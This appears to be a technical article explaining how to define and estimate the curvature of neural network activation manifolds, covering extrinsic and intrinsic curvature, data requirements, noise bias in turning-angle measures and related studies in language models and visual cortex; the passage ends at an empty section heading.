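# Methods for measuring the curvature of neural representation manifolds

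## What it means for a set of activations to be curved

A neural network computes in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, called an activation, for each item it processes. At a given layer, an image classifier has one activation per image, and a language model has one per token (a word or piece of a word). In Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available language model from Meta, each activation has 4,096 entries. These entries are the coordinates of a point in a space with 4,096 axes. The number of axes is called the ambient dimension, D. The activations for many inputs form a cloud of points in this space.

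These clouds are often curved. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by Anthropic, can predict where the line breaks fall in text with a fixed line width, which requires some record of how many characters are already on the current line. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, averaged the model's early-layer activations separately for each count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages trace a twisting curve that looks like a helix from some angles. A linear fit still predicts the count well, accounting for 98.5% of the variance, so good linear prediction doesn't prove that the underlying shape is straight.

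Curvature measures this bending. Measuring it is useful because many common operations on activations follow straight lines, such as averaging two activations or steering a model towards some behaviour by adding a fixed vector. *Representation Learning via Manifold Flattening and Reconstruction* (2023) points out that the straight line between two points on a curved shape rarely stays on the shape. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) cites experiments in which steering along the curved shape changed a language model's choices smoothly, while steering off it could destroy the model's fluency.

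### The manifold assumption and two counts of dimension

Nearly every method for measuring curvature assumes that the cloud of activations lies on or near a manifold, a smooth surface of much lower dimension than the space around it. The manifold near which a layer's activations lie is called the representation manifold. The most important property of a manifold is that d coordinates are enough to describe a small patch around any point, where d is the intrinsic dimension (Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux, 2025, *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*). The Earth's surface has d = 2 because latitude and longitude fix a place on it, even though the Earth sits in three-dimensional space. The manifold assumption can fail for real activations. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found that the days of the week in Llama-3.1-8B behave more like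 seven separate clusters than a continuous ring.

An idealised ring is the easiest curved shape to calculate with. A ring of radius 10 in a space of 4,096 dimensions will be the running example. It consists of all the points (10 cos θ, 10 sin θ, 0, …, 0), with the angle θ running once around the circle. Its intrinsic dimension is 1 because one number, θ, locates any point on it.

The linear dimension of a cloud of points is the number of perpendicular axes needed to account for a stated share of its variance, often 90%. Principal component analysis finds these axes and ranks them by how much of the variance lies along each. Points spread evenly around the ring have a variance of 50 along each of the first two coordinates, so one axis accounts for only half the total and the linear dimension is 2. Points spread evenly over an ordinary sphere have a third of their variance along each of three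 axes, so their linear dimension is 3, although the sphere's intrinsic dimension is 2. Gurnee and colleagues needed six axes to account for 95% of the variance in the 150 averages from Claude 3.5 Haiku, although those averages form a curve of intrinsic dimension 1.

### Tangent and normal directions

Up close, a smooth manifold looks flat. The tangent space at a point is the flat d-dimensional space that best matches the manifold near that point. For a curve it is a line, and for a surface it is a plane. At the point (10, 0, …, 0), the ring runs parallel to the second axis, so its tangent space is the line through that point in the direction (0, 1, 0, …, 0).

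Every direction perpendicular to the tangent space is a normal direction, and there are D − d independent ones. *Axiomatizing Neural Networks via Pursuit of Subspaces* (2026) illustrates tangent and normal directions with a circle in the plane, whose normal direction is the radial line. A ring in 4,096 dimensions has 4,095 independent normal directions but bends only towards the one that points to its centre. In real activations, the other 4,094 contain noise and whatever else the network is representing at the time.

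### How fast a curve turns

The curvature of a curve is how much its direction turns per unit of length. A trip around the ring covers 2π × 10, or about 62.8 units, and the direction of travel turns by 2π radians. Dividing the turn by the length gives a curvature of 0.1 radians per unit. The same arithmetic gives a circle of radius R a curvature of 1/R. A straight line has curvature zero.

Most curves turn faster in some places than in others, so the definition has to work at a single point. Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, use the osculating circle, the circle that shares the curve's position, velocity and acceleration at that point. If its radius is R, the curvature there is 1/R. They also give a formula that needs only the velocity v and the acceleration a of a point moving along the curve:

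κ = √[(v·v)(a·a) − (v·a)²] / (v·v)^(3/2)

On the ring, with θ as the time parameter, v·v and a·a both equal 100 and v·a is zero, so κ = 100/1,000 = 0.1. If the point travels twice as fast, v·v = 400 and a·a = 1,600, so κ = 800/8,000, which is again 0.1. Curvature doesn't depend on the speed of travel, so it is a property of the curve itself.

Curvature depends on the overall size of the curve. It has units of one over length, so doubling every activation turns the ring into one of radius 20 with curvature 0.05. *Computing the Riemannian curvature of image patch and single-cell RNA sequencing data* (Sritharan, Wang and Hormoz, 2021) illustrates this by comparing a marble, which is visibly round, with the Earth, which is so large that some people still think it is flat. A layer's curvature is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the size of its activation cloud. At a curvature of 0.1,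 a cloud 20 units across, like the original ring, forms a complete circle, while a cloud a tenth of a unit across barely bends.

### Height above the tangent space

A surface can bend by different amounts in different directions, and in high dimensions it can also bend towards many normals at once. We can describe all of this by the nearby manifold's height above the tangent space, measured along each normal.

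The ring's height above its tangent line at (10, 0, …, 0), measured towards the centre, is 10 − √(100 − t²), where t is the distance along the line from that point. The height is 0.05 at t = 1, 0.20 at t = 2 and 0.83 at t = 4. Doubling t roughly quadruples the height because, close to the point, the height is almost exactly ½ × 0.1 × t². The 0.1 is the curvature, and it is also the second derivative of the height at t = 0, where the height and its slope are both zero.

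The same construction works for any d. Choose perpendicular unit directions in the tangent space, with coordinates t₁, t₂ and so on, and let fₖ be the height in the k-th normal direction. Close to the point,

fₖ ≈ ½ Σ hₖ(i, j) tᵢ tⱼ

where the sum runs over all pairs of tangent directions and hₖ(i, j) is the second derivative of fₖ with respect to tᵢ and tⱼ. Each normal direction has its own d × d matrix of these numbers. Taken together, the matrices are the second fundamental form, the quadratic map that gives how fast the manifold leaves its tangent space in each direction. *Representation Learning via Manifold Flattening and Reconstruction* draws the parallel with calculus: the tangent space corresponds to a first derivative and this kind of curvature to a second, so it also measures how quickly the tangent space itself changes from point to point.

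The eigenvalues of one of these matrices are the principal curvatures for that normal direction, and the eigenvectors are the tangent directions in which the manifold bends by those amounts. A sphere of radius 10 has two principal curvatures of 0.1, since it bends equally in every direction. A cylinder of radius 10 has a principal curvature of 0.1 around the tube and zero along it. At a saddle point, the two principal curvatures have opposite signs.

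The number of principal curvatures grows quickly in activation space. *Data Representations' Study of Latent Image Manifolds* (Kaufman and Azencot, 2023) estimates them in image classifiers and obtains (D − d) × d at every data point. A manifold with d = 10 in D = 4,096 dimensions would have 40,860. Any usable result has to summarize these values, and some summaries depend on the choice of normal axes. If an analyst rotates the axes so that the ring's inward direction falls halfway between two of them, the ring's curvatures along those axes change from 0.1 and zero to about 0.07 each. The mean absolute value, which the paper uses, rises even though the ring has not changed, while the sum of squares stays at 0.01.

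### Extrinsic and intrinsic curvature

The curvature discussed so far is extrinsic, meaning how the manifold bends inside activation space. Intrinsic curvature can be detected from distances measured along the manifold alone. A manifold can have extrinsic curvature without intrinsic curvature. For example, rolling a flat sheet of paper into a scroll makes it bend away from its tangent plane at every point, but distances along the paper don't change, so its intrinsic curvature is still zero.

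A surveyor on a sphere could tell that its surface is curved by measuring the angles of a triangle. For example, the triangle that runs from the north pole to the equator, a quarter of the way around the equator, and back to the pole has three right angles. They add up to 270 degrees, whereas the angles of a flat triangle add up to 180. Sritharan and colleagues describe a related test. An arrow carried around the same triangle without being twisted comes back pointing 90 degrees away from its original direction.

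The Gauss equation connects the two kinds of curvature. Carl Friedrich Gauss found the original result for surfaces in three dimensions in the 1820s, and Jones (2024), in *Manifold Diffusion Geometry*, writes out the version for any number of normal directions. For two perpendicular tangent directions i and j, the intrinsic curvature of the patch they span is

K(i, j) = Σₖ [hₖ(i, i) hₖ(j, j) − hₖ(i, j)²]

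with the sum running over the normal directions. If the tangent directions line up with the principal ones, each term is simply a product of two principal curvatures. Intrinsic curvature is therefore in units of one over length squared.

On a sphere of radius R, the product is (1/R)(1/R) = 1/R², which is 0.01 when R = 10. On a cylinder, it is (1/R) × 0 = 0, which agrees with the paper scroll.

The product of two circles is a surface that needs four dimensions. Its points are (a cos α, a sin α, b cos β, b sin β), with a circle of radius a in the first two coordinates and a circle of radius b in the last two. A network's activations would have this shape if they placed the hour of the day on one circle and the month on another, in separate planes. As α changes, the point's path bends only towards the centre of the first circle, and as β changes, it bends only towards the centre of the second.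 The matrix for the first normal direction therefore has 1/a and 0 on its diagonal, the matrix for the second has 0 and 1/b, and all other entries are zero. The Gauss equation gives an intrinsic curvature of (1/a)(0) + (0)(1/b) = 0, so the surface is intrinsically flat everywhere even though it bends everywhere. A doughnut in three dimensions also closes up in two directions, but it has positive intrinsic curvature around its outer rim and negative around the hole.

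Every curve has zero intrinsic curvature, however much it bends in the surrounding space. The Gauss equation compares two different tangent directions, but a curve has only one, so i = j and the two terms cancel. A coiled thread can be pulled straight without stretching it, so measuring lengths along the thread can't reveal whether it is coiled. The ring has extrinsic curvature 0.1 but zero intrinsic curvature, and the twisting character-count curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku is also intrinsically flat.

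This matters for language models because most of the shapes found in them so far are curves or flat maps. In *Sky sphere representation in language models*, Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) report what they believe is the first exception that does not reduce to a combination of curves. They gave seven open models 25 prompts about what lies near each of 188 stars, constellations and other objects in the night sky, then predicted each object's position on the celestial sphere from the activations, using a linear fit to the other objects. In six of the seven models, the fit accounted for up to 65–85% of the variance, with median errors as low as 12 to 21 degrees. A flat star chart would need a longitude coordinate that jumps at the edge of the map, and the distances between activations showed no sign of such a jump. This is decent evidence for a sphere, but it comes from fitting positions, and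 nobody has yet measured the surface's curvature directly. The surface is probably a rough sphere at best, since constellations sit further from the centre than stars do.

Researchers disagree about which kind of curvature matters. Sritharan and colleagues set extrinsic curvature aside as an incidental result of how a manifold sits in space. Cayco Gajic and Pellegrino (2026), in *Geometry-aware similarity metrics for neural representations on Riemannian and statistical manifolds*, also favour intrinsic geometry. They trained small networks on one task from small or large initial weights, which lead to different solutions. Rotating one cloud of activations onto the other made the two solutions look nearly identical, while comparing lengths and angles along the two surfaces separated them clearly. But how a manifold sits in space is hard to call incidental inside a network, because the next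 layer multiplies the whole activation by a matrix. Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads (the parts of a language model that move information between tokens) that rotate one curve of counts to line it up with another, and intrinsic curvature would be zero throughout that computation.

### Which quantity each method measures

Turning-angle methods measure the angle between successive steps in a sequence of activations. On a finely sampled curve, this angle is approximately the extrinsic curvature multiplied by the step length. Methods that differentiate the network itself can obtain intrinsic geometry from the first derivatives and how they vary, or the second fundamental form from the second derivatives. Other methods fit a smooth surface to the points and differentiate that surface, which can be used to estimate either kind of curvature. For example, *Characterizing Neural Manifolds'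 Properties and Curvatures using Normalizing Flows* (2025) computes intrinsic curvature from a model fitted to neural activity. The second fundamental form can also be estimated from neighbouring points, by tracking how the tangent space rotates or by fitting a quadratic function to the points' heights above it. A gap between linear and intrinsic dimension doesn't estimate any of these quantities and is only indirect evidence that the cloud bends extrinsically somewhere.

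## How much data a curvature estimate needs

Curvature is a second derivative, but activations come as separate points, so estimating curvature requires inferring how the manifold behaves between them. Statisticians have proved how quickly the error of the best possible estimate falls as the number of points, n, grows. The rate depends on the manifold's intrinsic dimension and on how smooth it is.

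### Smoothness and reach

A manifold belongs to the smoothness class C^k if its height above each tangent space, as a function of position along that space, has k continuous derivatives. The ring of radius 10 is in every such class. A curve made of a straight line joined tangentially to an arc of the ring is not in C^2, because its curvature jumps from 0 to 0.1 at the join. The theorems below also assume a bound on the size of the derivatives.

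The reach of a manifold is the largest distance within which every point of the surrounding space has a unique nearest point on the manifold. The ring's reach is 10, since its centre is equally far from every point on it. A manifold's curvature is never more than one divided by its reach, so a sharp bend means a small reach. The reach is also small when two separate parts of the manifold pass close to each other. If two turns of a coil pass 1 unit apart, a point midway between them has two nearest points, so the reach is at most 0.5 however gently the coil bends.

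Aamari and Levrard (2017), in *Non-Asymptotic Rates for Manifold, Tangent Space and Curvature Estimation*, proved that if the reach can be arbitrarily small, the worst-case error in estimating a manifold's direction or curvature at a point stays above a fixed value, however many samples there are and however smooth each sheet of the manifold is. This is because two sheets can pass so close to the point that no estimator can determine which sheet's direction or curvature is the right one.

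### How fast the error can shrink

With a minimum reach in place, Aamari and Levrard found the smallest error that any estimator can guarantee for the worst manifold in the class. They assume noise-free points that cover the whole manifold fairly evenly. Up to a logarithmic factor, the error in the second fundamental form then shrinks like

n^(−(k−2)/d)

The ambient dimension D doesn't appear in the rate. The k − 2 becomes k − 1 for estimating the tangent space and k for estimating the position of the manifold. The estimator that achieves these rates takes all the neighbours within a radius h of a point, fits a d-dimensional plane and a polynomial of degree k − 1 above it, and computes the curvature from the quadratic terms.

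The exponent contains k − 2 because a sample can miss a small bump in the manifold. On a d-dimensional manifold, n sample points are roughly s = n^(−1/d) apart, so a bump of width s can fit between them. If the bump's height is about s^k, its k-th derivative stays the same size however small s is, because each derivative divides the height by another factor of s. The manifold with the bump is therefore still in the class. The data are identical with and without the bump, but the second derivatives differ by about s^(k−2), which is the rate above.

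If k = 2, that difference is s^0 = 1, so it doesn't shrink. With only two derivatives, no curvature estimator is uniformly consistent, meaning that no amount of data guarantees a small error across the whole class. A third derivative fixes this by limiting how quickly curvature can change between data points. *Efficient Weingarten Map and Curvature Estimation on Manifolds* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2019) notes that even a slightly perturbed straight line can have a curvature far from zero. For example, the ripple 0.001 sin(100x) stays within 0.001 of a straight line, but its curvature peaks at 0.001 × 100² = 10, a hundred times the ring's.

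To halve the error, n has to grow by a factor of 2^(d/(k−2)), ignoring the logarithm:

| Intrinsic dimension d | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 32 | 5.7 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 32 | 10 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 1,024 | 102 |

The data requirement is mild for a curve, such as the one Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to count characters. On a manifold of dimension d = 20 with three derivatives (k = 3), halving the error in the curvature estimate takes about a million times as many points. Halving the error in the tangent space takes about a thousand times as many, and halving the error in position about a hundred times as many. If the manifold has four derivatives, halving the curvature error takes about a thousand times as many points.

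An analyst can't simply choose a larger k to get a faster rate, because a finite sample doesn't reveal how smooth the manifold is. There could always be rough detail between the points. Faster rates also require higher-degree fits. In 20 dimensions, a quadratic has 210 coefficients for each normal direction, and the cubic terms add another 1,540, so each neighbourhood has to contain many more points.

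These rates describe the worst manifold in each class and leave out constants, so we can't calculate from them how many points a particular layer needs. Curvature may well be easier to estimate from real activations. Other estimators have similar rates, though. Cao and colleagues' estimator has a mean squared error of order n^(−4/(d+4)), assuming the tangent spaces are known exactly. At d = 20, halving its typical error would take about 4,000 times as many points.

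### The reach is also unknown

In *The Data Manifold under the Microscope*, Koulakis and Seibold (2026) point out that many guarantees depend on constants, including the reach, that can only be estimated from the manifold itself. For example, Aamari and Levrard's theorem requires the neighbourhood radius h to be no more than an eighth of the minimum reach, so h can be at most 1.25 on the ring. Someone who doesn't know the reach can't tell whether a chosen radius is allowed.

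The reach is the smallest value, over all pairs of points p and q, of the squared distance between them divided by twice the height of q above the tangent space at p. Every pair on the ring gives exactly 10. On most manifolds, the smallest value comes from a few pairs in the tightest place, and a sample may miss them. So if the tangent spaces are exact, an estimate from a sample is never too low and often too high, which makes large neighbourhoods look safer than they are.

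Koulakis and Seibold also quote convergence rates for estimating the reach when the tangent spaces are known. The error shrinks like n^(−1/d) if a near-collision determines the reach, but the guaranteed rate is only n^(−2/(3d−1)) if a sharp bend does. At d = 20, halving the error at the second rate would take roughly 760 million times as many points, so checking the assumption about the reach can be harder than estimating the curvature.

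Koulakis and Seibold generate data with known coordinates. They rotate, move and scale images in small regular steps, so they know which images are neighbours along each direction, and calculate derivatives from the differences between neighbours. On spheres of two to four dimensions, a hyperboloid and a torus, this was substantially more accurate than Sritharan and colleagues' estimator for unordered points, even when they gave that estimator the best radius for every point. But a grid with ten values per direction would need 10^20 images at d = 20, and they limit the approach to four or five dimensions.

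They also applied it to the layers of an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and reconstruct images. Curvature rose and reach fell in the deeper layers. If other networks behave the same way, a sample dense enough for an early layer may be too sparse for a later one.

### Choosing the neighbourhood radius

Real activations also contain noise, meaning any variation that moves them off the manifold. At a distance h from a point, the ring has bent away from its tangent line by about h²/20. At h = 1 that is 0.05, so noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per coordinate hides it. An estimate of curvature from a single neighbour is twice its height divided by h², which also multiplies the noise by 2/h²:

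| Distance h | True height | Curvature from the true height | Typical error from noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.100 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.101 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.83 | 0.104 | 0.0125 |
| 8 | 4.00 | 0.125 | 0.003 |

Averaging over N neighbours divides the noise error by about √N. Reducing it to 0.01 takes 400 neighbours at h = 1 but only two at h = 4. The overestimate at h = 8 occurs because the ring is no longer close to a parabola over that distance, so extra data at the same radius won't remove it. A large radius also averages over real changes in curvature, so an S-shaped curve that bends by 0.1 one way and then 0.1 the other could be measured as straight.

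Aamari and Levrard's error bound has the same two parts. As the radius h shrinks, a term proportional to h^(k−2) falls and a term proportional to σ/h² rises, where σ is the maximum noise magnitude. More data allow a smaller radius, but shrinking it helps only until the noise term dominates. They prove that, at a fixed noise level, the worst-case error can't shrink faster than n^(−(k−2)/(d+k)). With d = 20 and k = 3, halving the error would take at least eight million times more points. Their estimator doesn't reach that rate, and they suspect a better estimator exists. *Estimation of Local Geometric Structure on Manifolds from Noisy Data* (2025) notes the same gap for estimating the manifold's position.

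Noise also makes the data requirement depend on the ambient dimension. An error of 0.1 in each of 4,096 coordinates displaces an activation by about 6.4 units. Two activations that belong at the same place on the ring would then be about 9 units apart, so a neighbourhood of radius 1, or even 4, would usually contain no other activations. Aamari and Levrard's theorem does not cover this case, because it requires σ to be at most a quarter of h. One remedy is to average activations that share a label, as Gurnee and colleagues did for each character count. Averaging 100 independent activations at each position would reduce the displacement from 6.4 to 0.64.

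Kaslovsky and Meyer (2011), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Tangent Space Perturbation*, analysed this trade-off for local PCA, which estimates the tangent space by principal component analysis on a neighbourhood. In a simplified form, their error bound is only useful if

r²/(d+2) > σ²(√d + √(D−d)) + a curvature term proportional to r⁴

Here r is the radius measured along the tangent space and σ is the noise per coordinate. The left side is the variance along the manifold, which must be greater than what noise and bending contribute. For the ring in 4,096 dimensions with σ = 0.1, the noise term is 0.65, so r must exceed about 1.4. If curvature and noise are both large, no radius satisfies the condition.

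The best radius varies across a manifold because curvature and noise vary too. Kaslovsky and Meyer estimated tangent planes on a noisy surface in three dimensions. A small fixed radius gave planes with random orientations, and a large one gave tilted planes wherever the surface bent sharply. Choosing the radius separately for each point worked almost everywhere. Jones describes local PCA as sensitive to neighbourhood size and proposes a diffusion-based estimator that doesn't require choosing a size.

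Even with an adaptive radius, noise can make curvature estimates much less accurate. Zhang, Mezrag and colleagues (2025), in *Principal Curvatures Estimation with Applications to Single Cell Data*, choose one radius for the tangent plane and a second for the curvature, based on how much of the neighbours' variance the plane explains. They tested this on 5,000 points from surfaces in three dimensions. Without noise, the correlation between estimated and true intrinsic curvature was 0.996 on a torus and 0.988 on an ellipsoid. At a noise level of 0.1, it fell to 0.865 on the torus and 0.325 on the ellipsoid, and at 0.5 the ellipsoid's correlation was about zero. These are two-dimensional surfaces with a single normal direction, a much easier setting than a layer of a language model.

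### Curvature from the density of noisy points

Noisy points are densest near the manifold, so their density contains information about its shape. Chen, Li and Yao (2026), in *Estimation of Riemannian Quantities from Noisy Data via Density Derivatives*, use this to estimate curvature. They assume the points are spread uniformly over a manifold that is at least six times differentiable, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to every coordinate. Close to the manifold, the log density is roughly a constant minus v²/(2σ²), where v is the distance from it.

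Their estimator takes the matrix of second derivatives of the log-density. Its eigenvalues are close to −1/σ² in the D − d normal directions, where the density falls away steeply, and well above that in the d tangent directions. The eigenvectors for the d largest eigenvalues therefore span the tangent space. The estimator then uses third derivatives to calculate how this tangent space turns as the point moves, which gives the second fundamental form. If the density is known exactly, the error is of order v + σ². For manifolds with only one normal direction, a simpler formula that uses first and second derivatives has an error of order v + σ.

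For spheres and flat spaces, the first derivative alone is enough to estimate curvature, but only at points almost exactly on the manifold. The derivative is the sum of a curvature term and a term of size v/σ² that points back towards the manifold, where v is the point's distance from the manifold. On the ring with σ = 0.1, the curvature term is 0.05, but at a point 0.01 off the ring the second term is 1, twenty times larger. Chen and colleagues conclude that this formula can't recover curvature stably unless v is much smaller than σ².

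The estimators that use higher derivatives don't break down in this way, but their error still grows with v, and a typical noisy activation is far from the manifold, so the points need to be moved back towards it first. Chen and colleagues assumed in their tests that this had already been done. With σ = 0.05, they evaluated their estimates at points only about 0.004 to 0.015 from the surface, on two-dimensional tori in three and four dimensions.

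The density also has to be estimated, and the amount of data this takes depends heavily on the ambient dimension D. With a standard kernel estimate, which places a small smooth bump of density at each of the n data points, the sampling error for a general manifold shrinks like (log n/n)^(2/(D+10)). At D = 4,096, halving the error would take about 10^618 times as many points. The approach could only work on activations with a different density estimate, and Chen and colleagues suggest one possibility, neural networks trained to predict the gradient of the log-density.

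### Averages over balls

Two other methods replace second derivatives with averages over small balls of points. Both estimate intrinsic curvature, so neither is suitable for measuring how a curve bends.

Ollivier-Ricci curvature starts from a graph that joins every pair of points closer than some distance ε. For two nearby points x and y, let W be the smallest average distance needed to move the ball of neighbours around x onto the ball around y. The curvature between x and y is 1 − W/δ, where δ is the distance between them. On a flat surface W equals δ, so the curvature is zero. On a sphere W is smaller, because paths that start out parallel converge, and on a saddle it is larger. For small balls on a d-dimensional manifold, the result is approximately ε²/(2(d+2)) times the Ricci curvature in the direction from x to y. The Ricci curvature is the sum of d − 1 intrinsic curvatures, one for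 each plane containing that direction and one of the d − 1 tangent directions perpendicular to it.

On an ordinary sphere of radius 10 with ε = 1, the average move is only about 0.125% shorter than the distance between the centres. García Trillos and Weber (2023) proved in *Continuum Limits of Ollivier's Ricci Curvature on data clouds* that the rescaled estimate converges to the Ricci curvature, with an error of at most order ε + 1/(n^(1/d) ε³), ignoring a logarithmic factor. With the best choice of ε, this bound is of order n^(−1/(4d)). At d = 20, halving the bound takes about 10^24 times as many points, although the true error may fall faster.

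Their proof also needs accurate distances along the manifold. Straight-line distance is too short by about |x − y|³/24 times the squared extrinsic curvature in that direction. Over one unit on the same sphere, the shortfall is about 0.0004, a third of the 0.00125 that the method is meant to detect, and the proportion stays the same for smaller balls. García Trillos and Weber suggest adding the missing length back, but this requires estimating the second fundamental form, so the original problem of estimating curvature remains. An earlier proof does not need distances along the manifold, but *Discrete scalar curvature as a weighted sum of Ollivier-Ricci curvatures* (2025) notes that it covers only two-dimensional manifolds.

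*Diffusion Curvature for Estimating Local Curvature in High Dimensional Data* (Bhaskar, MacDonald and colleagues, 2022) estimates curvature using random walks. Each walk starts at a data point and moves between nearby points for a fixed number of steps. The diffusion curvature at the starting point is the probability that the walk ends in a ball around it, divided by the number of points in the ball. This value is higher where the manifold is positively curved, because balls there have less volume and a walk is more likely to stay near its start.

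The differences in volume are small too. On a sphere of radius 10, a disc of radius 1 has an area only 0.08% below that of a flat disc. If area is estimated by counting randomly scattered points, the disc must contain over a million of them before the random variation in the count is as small as this difference. Uneven sampling can easily produce a larger difference, and Bhaskar and colleagues list accurate sampling as a requirement. Their curvature values are never negative and are meaningful only relative to one another, so they can be used to rank points by curvature but not to tell whether a region is flat.

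In Zhang and colleagues' tests, diffusion curvature's correlation with true intrinsic curvature was 0.445 on the noise-free torus and 0.149 on the ellipsoid, far lower than their own method's. Several of them had helped develop diffusion curvature, so the comparison is unlikely to be biased against it.

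## Turning angles along a sequence of activations

Some inputs come in a fixed order, such as the frames of a video or the tokens of a sentence. Joining their activations in that order gives a path through activation space, and any three successive points on the path define a turning angle. Measuring this angle doesn't require choosing a neighbourhood radius or estimating an intrinsic dimension, but the result depends on the spacing of the points and on noise as well as on curvature.

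### From three activations to an angle

Start with the activations x₁, x₂, …, xₙ at one layer, one for each frame or token. Subtracting each activation from the next gives the steps v₁ = x₂ − x₁, v₂ = x₃ − x₂ and so on. The turning angle is the angle between two neighbouring steps:

t = arccos [ v₁ · v₂ / (|v₁| |v₂|) ]

The turning angle between consecutive steps is 0 degrees where the path continues straight, 90 where it makes a right-angled turn and 180 where it doubles back. A sequence of n activations has n − 1 steps and n − 2 turning angles, and researchers usually report the average. Papers often call this average "curvature", but it is an angle, whereas curvature has units of one over length.

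Twelve evenly spaced points on the ring of radius 10 are 5.18 units apart, and the path through them turns by 30 degrees at each point. With 120 points, the steps shrink to 0.52 units and the angles to 3 degrees, although the ring's curvature is 0.1 in both cases. On a circle of curvature κ, a step of length s and its turning angle t satisfy s = (2/κ) sin(t/2). For small angles in radians, this simplifies to

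t ≈ κs

so the turning angle has no fixed value until someone fixes the step. In a video, the step depends on the frame rate. In a language model, it depends on how the model's tokenizer splits text into tokens.

Unlike curvature, the turning angle stays the same if every activation doubles, which is convenient for comparing layers whose activations differ in overall size.

Another option is to divide out the step length, as Menger curvature does. Menger curvature is one over the radius of the circle through three points, which equals four times the area of their triangle divided by the product of its side lengths. The circle through any three points of the ring is the ring, so their Menger curvature is exactly 0.1 at any spacing.

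### Why noise gives an angle of 120 degrees

Suppose that each activation is a point on a smooth path plus independent noise, and let q be the mean squared length of the noise. Each measured step is then a true step of length s, plus the noise at its end, minus the noise at its start. The two noise terms add 2q to the step's mean squared length. The middle point of the three is the end of one step and the start of the next, so its noise enters the two steps with opposite signs and lowers their dot product by q on average. The measured cosine is therefore about

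(s² cos t − q) / (s² + 2q)

Without noise, this equals the correct value, cos t. It tends to −1/2, the cosine of 120 degrees, when the noise is much larger than the steps.

On the ring, noise with q = 9 displaces each point by about 3 units. In 4,096 dimensions, an error of only 0.047 per coordinate is enough to do this. The formula then gives the following values, and the last column is the Menger curvature of a triangle with the measured steps and angle:

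| Points on the ring | True step | True angle | Measured angle | Menger curvature (true value 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10.0 | 60° | 69.7° | 0.11 |
| 12 | 5.18 | 30° | 71.5° | 0.17 |
| 24 | 2.61 | 15° | 95.6° | 0.30 |
| 120 | 0.52 | 3° | 118.5° | 0.40 |

Denser sampling makes the estimate worse, because the steps between points shrink while the noise stays the same size. Extra points help the methods in the previous section by adding neighbours to each fit, but each turning angle uses only three points, however many are sampled. Averaging thousands of these angles doesn't remove the bias, because they are all too large. Wider spacing reduces the bias, but with six points the path is a hexagon and misses any finer bends in the curve.

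The 120 degrees also has a geometric explanation. Independent random points in a high-dimensional space are all nearly the same distance apart, so any three form a nearly equilateral triangle. Its interior angles are about 60 degrees, so a path along two of its sides turns by about 180 − 60 = 120 degrees. Hosseini and Fedorenko (2023), in *Large language models implicitly learn to straighten neural sentence trajectories*, checked this by simulating 8,408 random sequences of 6 to 19 points in 1,600 dimensions and found an average turning angle of 119.99 degrees.

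The baseline is different for a random walk, where the steps are independent. Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so the path turns by about 90 degrees at each point. A path with an average turning angle of 100 degrees is therefore straighter than a typical path through independent points but more bent than a typical random walk.

### Correcting the bias in recordings from the brain

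Language model researchers took the turning angle from neuroscience, where methods have to account for noise. In *Primary visual cortex straightens natural video trajectories*, Hénaff, Bai and colleagues (2021) tested whether responses to a video in V1, the first area of the cortex to process visual input, follow a straighter path than the video's pixels do. They recorded up to a few dozen neurons at a time in anaesthetised macaques. They showed the animals the frames of short film clips one by one in random order, 50 times each, then put the responses back into film order.

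They say that estimates of curvature in high-dimensional neural data suffer from "severe estimation bias", and their correction has three parts. First, they measured the distance between two frames by their discriminability, meaning the difference between the average responses relative to the noise. They calculated this from a fitted model of the neurons' variability. These distances are enough to calculate the turning angle, which depends only on the three distances between three points.

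In the second part, Hénaff and colleagues estimated the most likely average angle over a distribution of paths that fitted the data, because measuring the angles of the single best-fitting path gave badly biased results. They also excluded recordings in which successive frames were less than 0.25 units of discriminability apart, because the angles there were unreliable. This is expected from the noise formula, because noise dominates short steps.

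The third part is a null model. For each recording, they simulated a population of neurons with the same noise but with a path that turned exactly as much as the pixels did. They ran the full analysis on this population, subtracted the average simulated result from the real one, and called the difference relative curvature. In one recording, the pixels turned by 83 degrees, the simulated neurons by about 88 and the real neurons by 19, so the relative curvature was −69 degrees.

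The median relative curvature over 127 recordings of natural clips was −9.9 degrees, so V1 usually straightened them. The effect varied a lot and was individually significant in only 23 of the recordings. The researchers also made artificial clips that fade from the first frame of a film to the last, which follow a straight line in pixel space. V1 bent these, with a median relative curvature of 24.4 degrees over 119 recordings, so the procedure doesn't find straightening everywhere. The null model was also worth using, because in the two examples they describe in detail it removed about 5 degrees of bias, half the size of the median effect for natural clips.

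They also compared two frame rates and report that the pixel angles were largely preserved, with a correlation of 0.91 across clips. But the correlation can't show whether the angles depend on the step size, because it would be just as high if doubling the frame rate had halved every angle, as happens on a smooth curve.

This correction doesn't carry over directly to artificial networks. Most of them give the same activation each time they process the same input, so repeating the input doesn't help estimate q. Real content that changes independently from one frame or token to the next, such as the identity of each word, acts as noise in the formula. An analyst can't remove this content by averaging, and may want to keep it.

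*Exploring Perceptual Straightness in Learned Visual Representations* (Harrington, DuTell and colleagues, 2023) measured turning angles for 12 natural videos in many image networks. One of these networks has a first stage that imitates V1 and then adds random noise. In that network, the average turning angle fell through the first stage, then rose far above its value for the raw pixels when the noise was added. Setting the noise to zero made the angles in later layers smaller, but part of the increase remained, so noise wasn't the only cause.

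Harrington and colleagues also found that ordinary image classifiers have larger turning angles at their output layer than the pixels do. Most classifiers with adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist small image changes designed to fool it, have smaller angles than the pixels. The noise formula may explain this. If a network reacts strongly to tiny pixel changes, its activations will jitter from frame to frame, which moves the angle towards 120 degrees. Adversarial training could lower the angle by reducing the jitter, without straightening the underlying path. However, networks robust to blurring, shifts and other everyday corruptions showed no comparable straightening, so not every kind of stability is enough.

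### Sentences in language models

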